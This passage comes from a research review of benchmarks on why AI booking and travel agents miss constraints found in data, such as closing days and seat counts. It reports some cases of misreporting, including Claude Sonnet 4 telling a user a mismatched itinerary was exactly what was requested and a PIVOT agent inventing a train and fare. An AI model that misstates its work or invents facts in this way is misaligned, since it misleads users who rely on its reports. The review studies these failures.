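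Tool calls also show when an agent skipped a check but no harm resulted. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in six simulated cities, therefore checks both the evidence an agent collected and its final decision.

### Acting without looking

The most detailed evidence on skipped lookups comes from *Implicit Intelligence* (February 2026), in which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone scenarios. The agent receives a short request and descriptions of the apps, settings and devices it can use. It doesn't see the rules that govern them, such as a rule that a setting has no effect while the phone is silent, but it can discover what it needs by querying the phone. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone's responses from a written specification. The agent has up to 50 steps and can't ask the user questions. It passes only if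 it meets every criterion for the scenario.

GPT-5.2-pro had the highest pass rate, 48.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro with 38.5%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3p1, reached 27.3%, and the weakest overall, Gemma 3n E4B, reached 4.9%. Many failures were partial, since GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%, both well below GPT-5.

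These scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected for difficult scenarios. They had a language model make each draft harder until a test model failed, and kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one passed. The 48.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often an assistant would succeed on ordinary requests. It also covers more than environmental constraints, because 46 scenarios concern privacy and security and 33 concern accessibility, which often depends on unstated user needs.

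In their failure analysis, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that met some criteria but not others, focusing on cases where the agent could have found the missing information. In one scenario, a user wants help with captions during a lecture while their phone is playing a podcast and is connected to another device. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, but a single query would have shown that the audio was going to an Apple TV in Room 204, which has its own caption settings. Across eight models, agents failed to check the playback route in 73% of such scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash checked the route first and then changed the settings on the Apple TV.

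In a similar task with files, a user asked for help archiving old documents, some of which had the status "pending_legal" and should have stayed where they were. Agents could read that status in the file's metadata, but 68% archived the documents without checking it. As with booking a museum without opening its record, the request seemed complete and the exception appeared only in the data.

The percentages probably overstate how often agents skip checks in general, because they come from an analysis of partly failed runs and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reported only patterns that appeared in at least three models and five scenarios. Still, they show that agents often failed because they didn't make one available query, in tasks they otherwise handled competently.

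Giving six models a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably help. Their pass rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 1.5 points, far less than it gained from thinking on DeepPlanning. Reasoning may help an agent more with arranging facts than with deciding which facts to look for, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to be sure.

In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a large simulated set of tools, agents often assumed that the environment started out empty or in its default state, and bought redundant products as a result. An AI travel agent could make the same mistake by booking a hotel for someone who already has a reservation.

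### Overlooking a fact that the agent has retrieved

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares how often agents fail despite having the information they need with how often they fail because it is missing. The team took 30 failed runs by GPT-5 mini from each of two simulated environments and checked whether the needed information was already in the agent's context when it acted. In AppWorld, agents use nine everyday apps, and in ALFWorld, they do household chores by text commands.

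| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| The agent had the information but acted against it | 10 | 20 |
| Other | 9 | 2 |

The AppWorld column is the better guide to booking. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled those runs with a rubric that separates "no read" from "read but overlooked" and has another category for errors of logic or arithmetic. For ALFWorld, a script counted a run as overlooked whenever the agent had seen enough of the target objects but hadn't completed the chore, which could include an agent that knew where the apple was but failed to put it in the fridge. The AppWorld counts, 11 cases against 10, suggest that both problems are common, but the difference is too small to show which is more common.

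The two can also be hard to tell apart from results alone. In one of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, two people want to share a pair of AirPods, and the sound balance is far off-centre. The agent should turn on mono audio, so that each earbud plays the full sound, and centre the balance. One query returns both settings. Across 11 models, 89% of agents turned on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance. Those figures don't show whether the agents that left the balance off-centre skipped the query or received the balance setting and ignored it.

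*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) ran a more extreme test of whether agents act on useful information they didn't expect, placing complete solutions inside coding and app tasks. In AppWorld, the help text described a command that would return the solution to the current task. gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.54% of runs and used the command in 0.53%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found a solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but interacted with it in only 37% to 50%.

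These results are only loosely comparable to a missed closing day. An agent might ignore a file labelled as the solution because using it looks like cheating, but it has no such reason to ignore a museum's hours. A closing day is also an ordinary part of a record the agent asked for. Still, the experiment shows that a fact's presence in the tool output is poor evidence that it affected what the agent did next.

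Failures to compare are easiest to identify when the agent repeats the fact and then acts against it. In some LiveGeo tasks, conditions change while the agent is working, for example when a restaurant becomes unavailable. Zhou and colleagues found that in 36.4% of runs where the agent had observed every relevant change, it reported the changes correctly but still reached a wrong decision. Neither a missing query nor an overlooked field can explain those failures.

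Sometimes the two facts come from the agent's own bookings. In a case study from *COMPASS*, a travel benchmark from October 2025, a simulated user wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone, with four nights in a hotel. Claude Sonnet 4 searched for flights from 5 to 10 August and from 12 to 17 August, but for a hotel from 5 to 9 August. With the earlier flights, the traveller would have had nowhere to sleep on the last night. The agent told the user that the itinerary was "exactly what you requested", with five days and four nights. The dates in the tool calls don't match, but a user who read only the agent's explanation would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

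### Misstating a fact in the plan

An agent can also replace the data with something false, which the DeepPlanning study calls "fact displacement". The example of a two-day trip from Hangzhou to Shaoxing in *PIVOT* shows how far one false statement can spread through a plan.

The user wanted a train between 6:00 and 7:00 and a visit to the Keyan Scenic Area. The agent's train search returned a truncated list with a single option, which left at 16:30, so the agent invented a train at 06:40. Its plan also gave a fare of 16 yuan instead of 520. It scheduled the Keyan visit for 17:35, although the site closes at 17:00, and allowed 50 minutes instead of the recommended two and a half to four hours. PIVOT traces the late arrival and the compressed first day to the invented train.

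This plan includes a visit to a closed site. The tool calls suggest that the error began with an incomplete train search, although someone who checked only the opening hours might think the agent had overlooked the closing time. A benchmark that counts visits outside opening hours would correctly record an error here, but its designers would learn little about how to prevent it.

Newer models often make unsupported claims too. Zhou and colleagues assigned a main cause to each failed LiveGeo run in which conditions stayed the same. The largest category was "evidence hallucination", in which agents make geographic claims that their evidence doesn't support. It accounted for 37.3% of failures across nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This category may overlap with skipped lookups, because an agent that never checks a venue's hours may make them up. Language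 models proposed and reviewed the causes, so the shares are less certain than the pass rates.

### When one booking changes another

An agent can apply a constraint correctly at first and then break it while revising the plan. Suppose it finds that a restaurant closes at 14:00 and schedules lunch for 12:30. It then discovers that the main museum is closed on Mondays and substitutes another one across town. The new museum takes longer to reach, so the agent moves lunch to 14:30, when the restaurant is closed. Replacing the museum was sensible, but the agent should have checked the restaurant's hours again before moving lunch.

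The AirPods scenario is a small example of this problem. Turning on mono audio pauses the podcast, so an agent that starts playback first and then fixes the sound leaves the two listeners in silence. In a successful run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter show, the agent corrected both sound settings and then resumed the podcast.

Trips create longer chains of constraints. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai et al., 2025) sets tasks around 20 US national parks, using data on more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers from commercial sources. It also includes 50 mock permits for hikes and tours, modelled on high-demand permits such as the one for Half Dome in Yosemite. A permit search returns the dates that are still available. If the only free date for a hike is 14 August, the traveller has to be at the park that day, which limits the flights, and the flights determine the hotel nights.

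The benchmark has 142 tasks that involve only a hotel, 69 that add flights and 70 that add flights and a permit. A simulated user reveals the requirements over several turns. Qin and colleagues found the valid combinations for each task by exhaustive search, then accepted an agent's answer if at least one recommended itinerary met all the hard constraints.

| Model, October 2025 | Hotel | Hotel and flight | Hotel, flight and permit |
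|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 89.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.4% | 68.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 47.8% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.0% | 17.4% | 2.9% |

Qwen3 32B was slightly better than GPT-4o at finding a hotel but almost never produced an acceptable trip with all three bookings. Success with single bookings is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can coordinate several. GPT-5 did best but still failed on about a quarter of the trips with permits.

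The decline can't be attributed to the permits alone, because adding services also means more searches, a budget to divide and limits such as the driving time from the airport to the hotel. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with permits than with flights and hotels alone, perhaps because a permit date narrows the search. Qin and colleagues don't report how often an agent chose a date on which the permit was unavailable. The simulated user objected to some unsuitable recommendations, so an agent working alone might have done worse.

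COMPASS also found that agents often stop searching too early. To find the cheapest of four August weekends at Yosemite, for example, an agent has to check all four. When GPT-5 found a valid trip, that trip was among the best 5% of options over 80% of the time if the task needed one search, but only about 60% of the time if it needed more than five. An agent that stops after the first workable flight has no alternatives ready if it later learns that the permit is for another day.

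Coordination was still difficult in November 2026. On LiveGeo's long trips, which link activities, hotel times and daily budgets, the nine models averaged 3.4% even when nothing changed during the task. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 8.7%. The nine models averaged 30.8% on tasks that required coordinating several people, such as a dinner for three who set out from different places. This suggests a chain of dependent decisions is harder for them than a single decision with several conditions.

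### Facts that change before the purchase

Even a correct plan can go out of date before the agent pays. This cannot happen in a fixed sandbox, but LiveGeo has 149 tasks that each come in a fixed and a changing version. Both versions start with the same request and data, but in the changing version, events occur on a simulated clock and alter the correct answer.

Average success across the nine models fell from 19.1% to 5.7% when only events relevant to the task occurred, and to 4.0% when unrelated events occurred too. Zhou and colleagues attributed 79.4% of failures in the changing versions to poor monitoring of changes. Agents made about 72% to 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. Even when an agent had already looked up the affected information, it never checked it again after the change in about a third of runs.

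To separate finding a change from using it, Zhou and colleagues told three models about every relevant event. The models' average success rate was 21.9% in the fixed version, 16.3% when they were told about the changes and 7.2% when they had to find the changes themselves. Of the 14.7 percentage points lost, 9.1 came from having to find the changes and 5.6 from difficulty in using them.

LiveGeo can't show how often a booking goes wrong for this reason, because every one of its changing tasks was built to include a relevant change. It also tests decisions and plans, not payments. An airline's website would normally refuse to sell four people the last two seats, so the agent would at least get an error. If a museum changes its hours after the agent has planned the visit, the agent gets no error, and the friends might find out only at the door.

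### Travellers who relied on ChatGPT

In the best-documented case of a traveller getting into trouble over a closing time, Dana Yao and her husband, Robert, used ChatGPT in 2025 to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026), ChatGPT told them that the last ropeway down left at 17:30, but the service had already closed when they reached the summit. The database links the case to three press reports, including the BBC's 2025 article "The perils of letting AI plan your next trip".

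The plan broke an environmental constraint, the ropeway's closing time, but the incident record doesn't show whether ChatGPT searched for the timetable. If it answered from its training data, it had no current closing time to overlook. If it found an outdated page, the time it retrieved was wrong. The error counts as missing an available fact only if ChatGPT retrieved the correct time and then changed or ignored it.

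The OECD's *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a second case, in which two people followed a ChatGPT-planned route near Vancouver, were unprepared for snow on the trails, and needed help from local rescue teams. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the incident partly to inaccurate or insufficiently detailed output. The summary doesn't establish whether ChatGPT had access to current trail conditions or whether the hikers disregarded a warning.

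Both cases show that a missed constraint can put people in danger. They are not evidence that agents overlook constraints when they have the right data, because nobody has published what ChatGPT had retrieved.

Outdated information can also lead AI systems to recommend venues that have closed permanently. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) compared AI recommendations of restaurants, cafes and bars with a complete census of venues. Of roughly 12,400 valid recommendations, 93 (about 0.7%) were for permanently closed venues, 14 different ones in total. The true share could be higher, since 12.1% of the recommendations had no match in the census even after further checks. The audit didn't check whether venues would be closed on the day of a visit, which is the problem the four friends would face in December.

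## Why would a stated requirement be handled more reliably than a fact in the data?

If agents respect a requested hotel star rating more reliably than a museum's closing day, part of the cause may lie outside the language model. Search tools can make one condition easier to meet than the other, and a trip often involves more opening hours and closing days than user requests. The model may also give more weight to whatever stands out in the request, its training may have rewarded following requests above all, or it may lose track of values in long tool outputs. Very little of the evidence for any of these explanations comes from booking tasks.

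### Search tools filter by what travellers ask for

In DeepPlanning, the hotel search has a "hotelStar" argument. If the agent sets it to 3, the tool returns only three-star hotels, and the agent can pick any of them without checking the ratings. The flight search accepts an origin, a destination, a date and a seat class, but no party size or minimum number of seats, so it can return a flight with too few seats for the group.

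The attraction tools work like the flight tools. One lists attractions by city and type, and another returns the details of an attraction by name. Neither accepts a date, so neither can exclude a museum that is closed on the day of the visit. The tool and database tables that Zhang and colleagues published show how most of the December conditions would divide.

| Condition | Argument that carries it | What the agent has to do |
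|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 December | "depDate", "checkinDate", "checkoutDate" | Enter the dates |
| Three-star hotel | "hotelStar" | Enter the rating |
| Hotel with a washing machine | None | Read each hotel's "services" field |
| Total under 6,000 yuan | None | Add up the prices |
| Enough seats for four | None | Compare "seat_status" with the party size |
| Museum open on Monday | None | Compare "closing_dates" with the day of the week |

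The nine travel tools have five optional arguments in total: hotel star rating, hotel brand, attraction type, flight seat class, and train seat class. A traveller might ask for any of these, but none covers a limit the traveller wouldn't know about.

The closing day is also easy to miss because the agent first learns that the "closing_dates" field exists when it reads a record. The description of the attraction tool mentions opening hours, a ticket price and a recommended visit duration, among other things, but not closing days. The agent's instructions name the fields for minimum and maximum visit times but not "closing_dates".

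We can only infer from the published tables that these differences cause errors, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a version of the tools with extra filters. The washing machine is a reason for caution, because it is a stated requirement without a tool argument. So are two of their examples, a flight that leaves after 7:00 and the highest-rated restaurant nearby. If missing arguments were the whole explanation, agents would overlook washing machines about as often as closing days. DeepPlanning doesn't report errors for individual requirements, so its results can't show whether they do. But the lodging experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek described earlier fits the explanation, since those models often chose places that broke the user's stated rules when they had to filter a list themselves.

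In the shopping tasks, the tool that adds a product to the cart checks the stock, so an agent that tried to buy four of an item with two left would presumably find out. In the travel tasks, the agent only writes an itinerary, and no tool rejects a flight with too few seats. Zhang and colleagues found more implicit errors per failed run in travel than in shopping, but the two kinds of task differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence that the stock check explains the gap.

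Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that missing filters matter in *LongFuncEval*. They merged responses from booking.com's interfaces for flights, hotels, car hire and attractions to imitate searches with fewer filtering arguments. Seven models then answered questions about the data, such as which cars came with free cancellation. As the responses grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), performance at retrieving the answers fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by about 91% for Mistral Large. Most of these models date from 2024, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to current agents. The experiment still shows that a missing filtering argument can hurt performance, because the model has to read more and do the filtering itself.

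### More conditions, more chances to fail

Even if an agent handled every condition equally well, it could still break environmental constraints more often because there are more of them. Suppose the user states three requirements and the agent meets each one 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent meets all three on about 91% of trips (0.97³).

Now suppose the trip includes nine venues, and for each one the agent has to find the record, read the hours and compare them with the timetable, for a total of 27 steps. At 97% per step, it gets all of them right in 44% of trips (0.97²⁷). To reach 91%, it would need to get each step right 99.66% of the time, or make about a ninth as many errors.

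This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that doesn't open venue records will make errors at many venues at once, while a careful agent may get them all right. If errors cluster strongly enough, the number of checks has little effect on the share of trips without any error. With the same 97% average, that share could be anywhere from 19% to 97%, depending on how often errors coincide. For three requirements, the range is only 91% to 97%.

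The example also favors the user's requirements by assuming that each takes one step. That is fair for a star rating, which goes straight into a search argument, but checking for a washing machine takes three steps, as checking a closing day does. The agent would meet all three requirements of this kind in 76% of trips. If only two of the nine venues had hours that could spoil the plan, six steps would matter, and the agent would get them all right in 83% of trips. With these figures, the agent would fail on stated requirements more often than on opening hours.

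So the explanation depends on how many environmental facts restrict the plan and how many steps the tools leave to the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on trips of two to seven days and found that their combined scores fell as the trips got longer. They also found that agents were more likely to skip searches when a trip had more required attractions. This suggests that reliability at each step falls as the number of steps grows. The calculation with a fixed 97% doesn't account for that. However, longer trips also need more coordination, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of checks.

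This candidate cause needs the fewest assumptions about how models work. It can explain why whole plans break environmental constraints so often, but it gives no reason to think any single fact is "harder to detect" than a user's request.

### The car-wash question

Another possibility is that models give too much weight to whatever stands out most. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The owner has to drive because the car must be there, but the question mentions only the short distance. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

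The Heuristic Override Benchmark measures how common such mistakes are, using 500 short prompts in which a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated constraint. The constraints fall into five families: something must be present, the means can't do the job, a precondition fails, a service doesn't offer what the user needs, or a step or time window is missed. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the prompts where a constraint applied. They averaged 61.5% when an object had to be present, as in the car-wash question, and between 81.7% and 93.3% in each of the other families. The family that includes time windows, which is the closest to a closing day, wasn't the main source of errors.

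Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, it averaged 84.3% with a weak cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured how seven openly available models weighed distance against the constraint. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with questions about going to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if it is close. All seven models became more inclined to drive as the distance grew, much as they did for coffee, whereas a model that treated the car's presence as a strict condition would prefer driving to the car wash at any distance. The need for the car added a roughly constant push towards driving, but in six models it was too weak to overcome the preference for walking at short distances. Those six switched to driving at some distance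 between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

### One scenario in four versions

A model can also answer "drive" to the car-wash question correctly just because it always prefers the more cautious option, without considering where the car has to be. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman tried to separate such answers from ones that take the constraint into account. They put 100 scenarios from the Heuristic Override Benchmark into four versions. In the original, the constraint applies but isn't stated. In another, it no longer applies, as when the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The other two add a sentence to the original, either one that states the constraint or an irrelevant one of similar length.

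They tested 14 models in May 2026. The table gives the accuracy of six of them.

| Model | Constraint applies, unstated | Constraint removed | Constraint stated | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 77.9% | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 93.8% | 72.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 63.2% |
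| Qwen3-14B | 76.2% | 76.5% | 94.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% |

Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout, over-applied constraints. Their accuracy was 13 to 29 points lower when the constraint was removed, because they kept giving the answer the constraint would have required. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B under-applied constraints, and their accuracy was 10 and 19 points lower when the constraint applied. The other five models were about equally accurate in both cases.

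Stating the constraint helped every model, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. Li, Krishnan and Padman report gains of 2 to 29 points over a version of the question with an irrelevant sentence. However, that sentence lowered the accuracy of all 14 models. Compared with the original question, stating the constraint added between 0.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 18.2 for Qwen3-14B. The gains are still large for some models, but models that already handle unstated constraints well have little room to improve.

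### Probes and patching

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that models know the constraint but don't use it. To support this, Li, Krishnan and Padman looked inside two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that is used to predict something about the prompt from those numbers, in this case whether the constraint applied or had been removed.

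On scenarios outside its training data, the best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal states therefore differ consistently depending on whether the constraint applies. But a stronger probe signal went with only a slightly stronger preference for the correct answer. The correlations were 0.13 and 0.22, below the 0.30 that the researchers had set in advance as evidence that the model was using the information.

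A probe only shows that information is present, so the researchers used activation patching to test directly whether it affects the answer. They ran the model on the version of the prompt that states the constraint and saved the numbers one layer produced at the end of the prompt. They then ran the version that leaves the constraint unstated, replaced the numbers at the same point with the saved ones, and measured how the model's preference for the correct answer changed.

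In Qwen3-14B, that preference rose by 6.4 nats (a logarithmic unit), which took the average odds in favour of the correct answer from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. When the researchers patched the same numbers into the version without the constraint, the preference for the correct answer fell by only 0.84 nats, so the patch did more than make the model more cautious. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect on the original question (−0.07 nats).

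This is good evidence that a single internal state can change Qwen3-14B's decision, but weaker evidence that the model had already represented the constraint and failed to use it. Qwen3-14B favoured the correct answer on average even before the patch, and the internal state that helped came from a prompt that stated the constraint. As Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge, the null result in GPT-OSS-20B could mean that one layer was the wrong place to intervene.

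A probe trained on pairs from the Heuristic Override Benchmark may partly detect differences in wording instead of the constraint. Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of these pairs and found that only four met their standard for differing minimally. The versions with and without the constraint differed in length by about ten words on average.

### Prompting and longer reasoning

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested ten models with four prompts that should help if models know a constraint but don't use it. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, break the goal into steps, or imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. On average, they raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points when a constraint applied. When the constraint had been removed, accuracy fell by 28 to 65 points. The prompts made models mention the constraint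 far more often, whether or not it mattered.

Longer reasoning produced an even more lopsided result. Four models received nominal thinking budgets of 256 to 16,384 tokens. They got 78% to 89% right when the constraint applied but at most 22% when it didn't, and the size of the budget made little difference. This is partly because DeepSeek-R1 ignores the budget setting and Anthropic's models raise any budget below 1,024 tokens to that minimum.

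These collapses are probably exaggerated. The results include an impossible accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a language model graded all the answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 was given a description of the constraint and asked to grade answers to questions from which the constraint had been removed, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 answers in the study correctly. The judge that Li, Krishnan and Padman used can't have been that strict throughout, since the models scored between 50% and 87% on the same questions without special prompts. But it may have penalised long answers that discussed the missing constraint.

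Li, Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the test with 100 scenarios that human raters had checked. The two main versions of each scenario differ by only one or a few words, such as moving a lamp instead of a couch. A program read the models' choices, so no judge was needed. In cases where the constraint didn't apply, ten models, in versions from July 2026, still chose the answer it would require 12% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the human raters. The models therefore do tend to over-apply constraints, although the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 18%, less than half of what the earlier accuracy implies.

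Prompting did little good or harm on the rebuilt test. The researchers measured selectivity, the difference between how often a model chooses the constrained answer when it should and when it shouldn't. Asking Claude Opus 4.6 to think step by step lowered its selectivity by 1 point, whereas the figures from Li, Krishnan and Padman imply a loss of 37. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model that the researchers chose in advance for the main analysis, only one clearly helped. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 4 points. However, the prompt to imagine something unavailable, which they analysed separately, lowered the same model's selectivity by 31 points.

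Instructions that work well in a short prompt can fail in a longer one. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) reports that asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action raised its success on the car-wash question from 0% to 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100% with the same short prompt, but 0% and 30% when the instructions were included in two versions of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product. In one case, the model first answered that the owner should walk and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. Jo blames other instructions in the longer prompt that encouraged the model to lead with a conclusion. The test used one question, with 20 trials per version, and Jo was testing his own product.

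### From puzzles to bookings

These puzzles involve no tools or data, so the model has to infer the constraint from general knowledge. An agent has to look up a museum's closing day, so weak inference can't explain why it fails to open the museum's record.

Once the agent has opened the entry that lists the closing day, that day is in its context, just as the constraint is in the version of the puzzle that states it. Each of the 14 models got at least 86% of those questions right, which is evidence against salience as a full explanation for missed closing days. But the puzzle is probably easier, because the added sentence stands beside a single question. In a booking task, the closing day is one field among many, and the agent may not need it until much later, when it fills in Monday's timetable.

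The scarce flight is a closer match because DeepPlanning's instructions don't contain a rule about seats. A low fare could act like the short distance to the car wash. If a model treats the number of seats as one consideration among several, a large enough saving might outweigh it, even though four people can't travel on two seats. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by varying the fare while keeping the number of seats fixed.

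Over-applied constraints would also show up differently in a travel plan. An agent that assumes museums are closed on Mondays might avoid one that is open. Its plan would be feasible but worse than necessary, and checking it against opening hours would not reveal the problem.

### Training agents to find what they expect

Training rewards language models for helpful answers to users' requests, so they may have learned to treat the request as the full list of conditions. This is plausible, but there appears to be no direct test of it from 2025 or 2026. Such a test would train two copies of a model, rewarding one only for meeting the request and the other for also producing feasible plans, and then compare how often they missed closing days. One reason for doubt is that DeepPlanning includes the rule about opening hours in the agent's instructions, so a habit of following instructions should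 help the agent.

The closest evidence comes from Engländer and colleagues, who hid complete solutions in coding and app environments and found that agents often saw them without using them. Agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it in the user's prompt or in the agent's first reasoning step. This suggests that agents give the same information more weight when it comes with the request than when they find it in the environment.

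Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents had avoided the solution because they suspected a trap. They had a language model examine the reasoning the agents wrote after seeing the solution and not using it. The reasoning generally didn't mention the solution at all. Agents that had suspected a trap would more likely have written something about it.

Engländer and colleagues also compared two versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning model, one with extra training on AppWorld and the other with extra training on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the specialised model solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). They suggest that, in typical training examples, tool outputs always fit the expert's plan, so the model learns to fetch the expected information and continue. An agent with this habit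 could read a museum's daily hours and overlook the day it closes.

That account remains a hypothesis. The difference between the two models is small, and three attempts to train agents to use unexpected information failed. Extra training on specific tasks is probably not the only source of the habit. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had seen, even when their extra training had never included it.

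### Values in long tool outputs

Long outputs are often suspected of causing agents to miss facts in the data, and older results from Kate and colleagues support this. More recent evidence points to a different problem. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (October 2026), Zhang, Chundur and colleagues had agents answer 158 multiple-choice questions using a program that simulates water chemistry. The program writes reports of up to 846,800 characters, and each question is about one result. In one condition, the agent received the report directly, with the middle cut out if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In another, it received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted.

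When given the full report, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answered correctly 94% to 99% of the time if the correct value appeared in what they read. Length alone rarely stopped them from using a value. When given only the table of contents, however, they did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models often relied on a smaller file they had asked the program to create. This file gave the same result with more digits, and the models sometimes chose a wrong option because they cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, but hardly changed for GPT-5.4.

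*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* also tested this explanation by telling agents to answer from the report. They then almost always opened it, and when they saw the correct value, they used it about 99% of the time. An instruction to round correctly made no such difference, so the main problem seems to have been which file the agents chose.

A travel agent could make the same mistake with its own notes. Suppose it reads the museum's record on the first search and writes down only "09:00 to 17:00". If it builds the timetable from that note, it can't account for the day the museum is closed, however short or clear the original record was. No published study appears to have tested this in booking tasks.

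The chemistry questions specified exactly which value to find, whereas nobody tells a travel-planning agent to look for a Monday closure. The agents studied by Engländer and colleagues weren't looking for a solution file either, and they often ignored it even when it appeared in a short list. The two experiments suggest that whether an agent is looking for a fact matters more than how much text surrounds it. An agent asked for a washing machine has a reason to read the "services" field, but no request directs it to "closing_dates".

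## Does an agent plan correctly once it has every opening hour and free slot?

Giving an agent every fact at the start can help show whether it missed a fact or failed to plan around it. ByteDance's Seed team did this with *WorldTravel*, a benchmark it released in February 2026. On 30 tightly scheduled tasks, supplying every opening hour, free slot and travel time hardly changed how many plans worked.

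### The tasks and the web pages

WorldTravel has 150 tasks, 30 each in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. The agent plans from 2,003 imitation web pages that cover 36 attractions, 25 restaurants and 26 hotels. Most are booking pages, one for each attraction and restaurant on each day in August. The agent has eight tools and can make up to 30 tool calls per task.

An agent needs information from several sources to plan a visit. The entry times are on a booking page, the recommended length of stay is in a travel guide, and the journey times are in a table for the whole city. The tools return text descriptions in one version of the benchmark and screenshots in the other, where a sold-out slot may appear as a greyed-out button.

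Each task has 10 to 23 constraints, averaging more than 15. Of these, 6 to 13 are hard constraints on timing, and a plan is feasible only if it meets them all. The others are soft constraints, which check whether the agent worked out the right prices and chose the right hotel.

The team deliberately made the timing tight, so the scores, like DeepPlanning's, are weak evidence of how often an agent would spoil an ordinary holiday.

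### Four timing conditions

WorldTravel defines the hard constraints in terms of an activity *i*, which starts at sᵢ and finishes at fᵢ, and the next activity, *j*.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Entry slot | sᵢ ∈ Rᵢ | The visit starts at one of the times still free on the booking page (Rᵢ) |
| Opening window | [sᵢ, fᵢ] ⊆ Wᵢ | The whole visit falls within the hours when the venue is open (Wᵢ) |
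| Minimum stay | fᵢ − sᵢ ≥ pᵢ | The visit lasts at least pᵢ minutes |
| Travel and arrival buffer | sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ | The next activity starts late enough to allow for the journey (τᵢⱼ) and for arriving early to queue or pass security (δⱼ) |

The Monday closure in the December example is part of the opening window, since the museum has no open hours on that date. Most of these values depend only on the environment, but the minimum stay also depends on the travellers. For example, a thorough museum visit with children might need at least 180 minutes, while elderly visitors who skip the stairs might need less time than others.

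### A family's day in Berlin

In one of the published tasks, a family of four wants to visit the DDR Museum, the Berlin Story Bunker and the Berliner Dom on 5 August. They also want lunch at one restaurant, Zur, and a long dinner at another, Rutz. The task has 12 hard constraints: four entry times, five minimum stays and three arrival buffers of 15 minutes.

The schedule below meets them. The journey times and the dinner slot are hypothetical, but the other requirements come from the task.

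| Time | Activity | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–12:00 | DDR Museum | Enter at 10:00, stay at least 120 minutes |
| 12:10–13:10 | Lunch at Zur | Stay at least 60 minutes |
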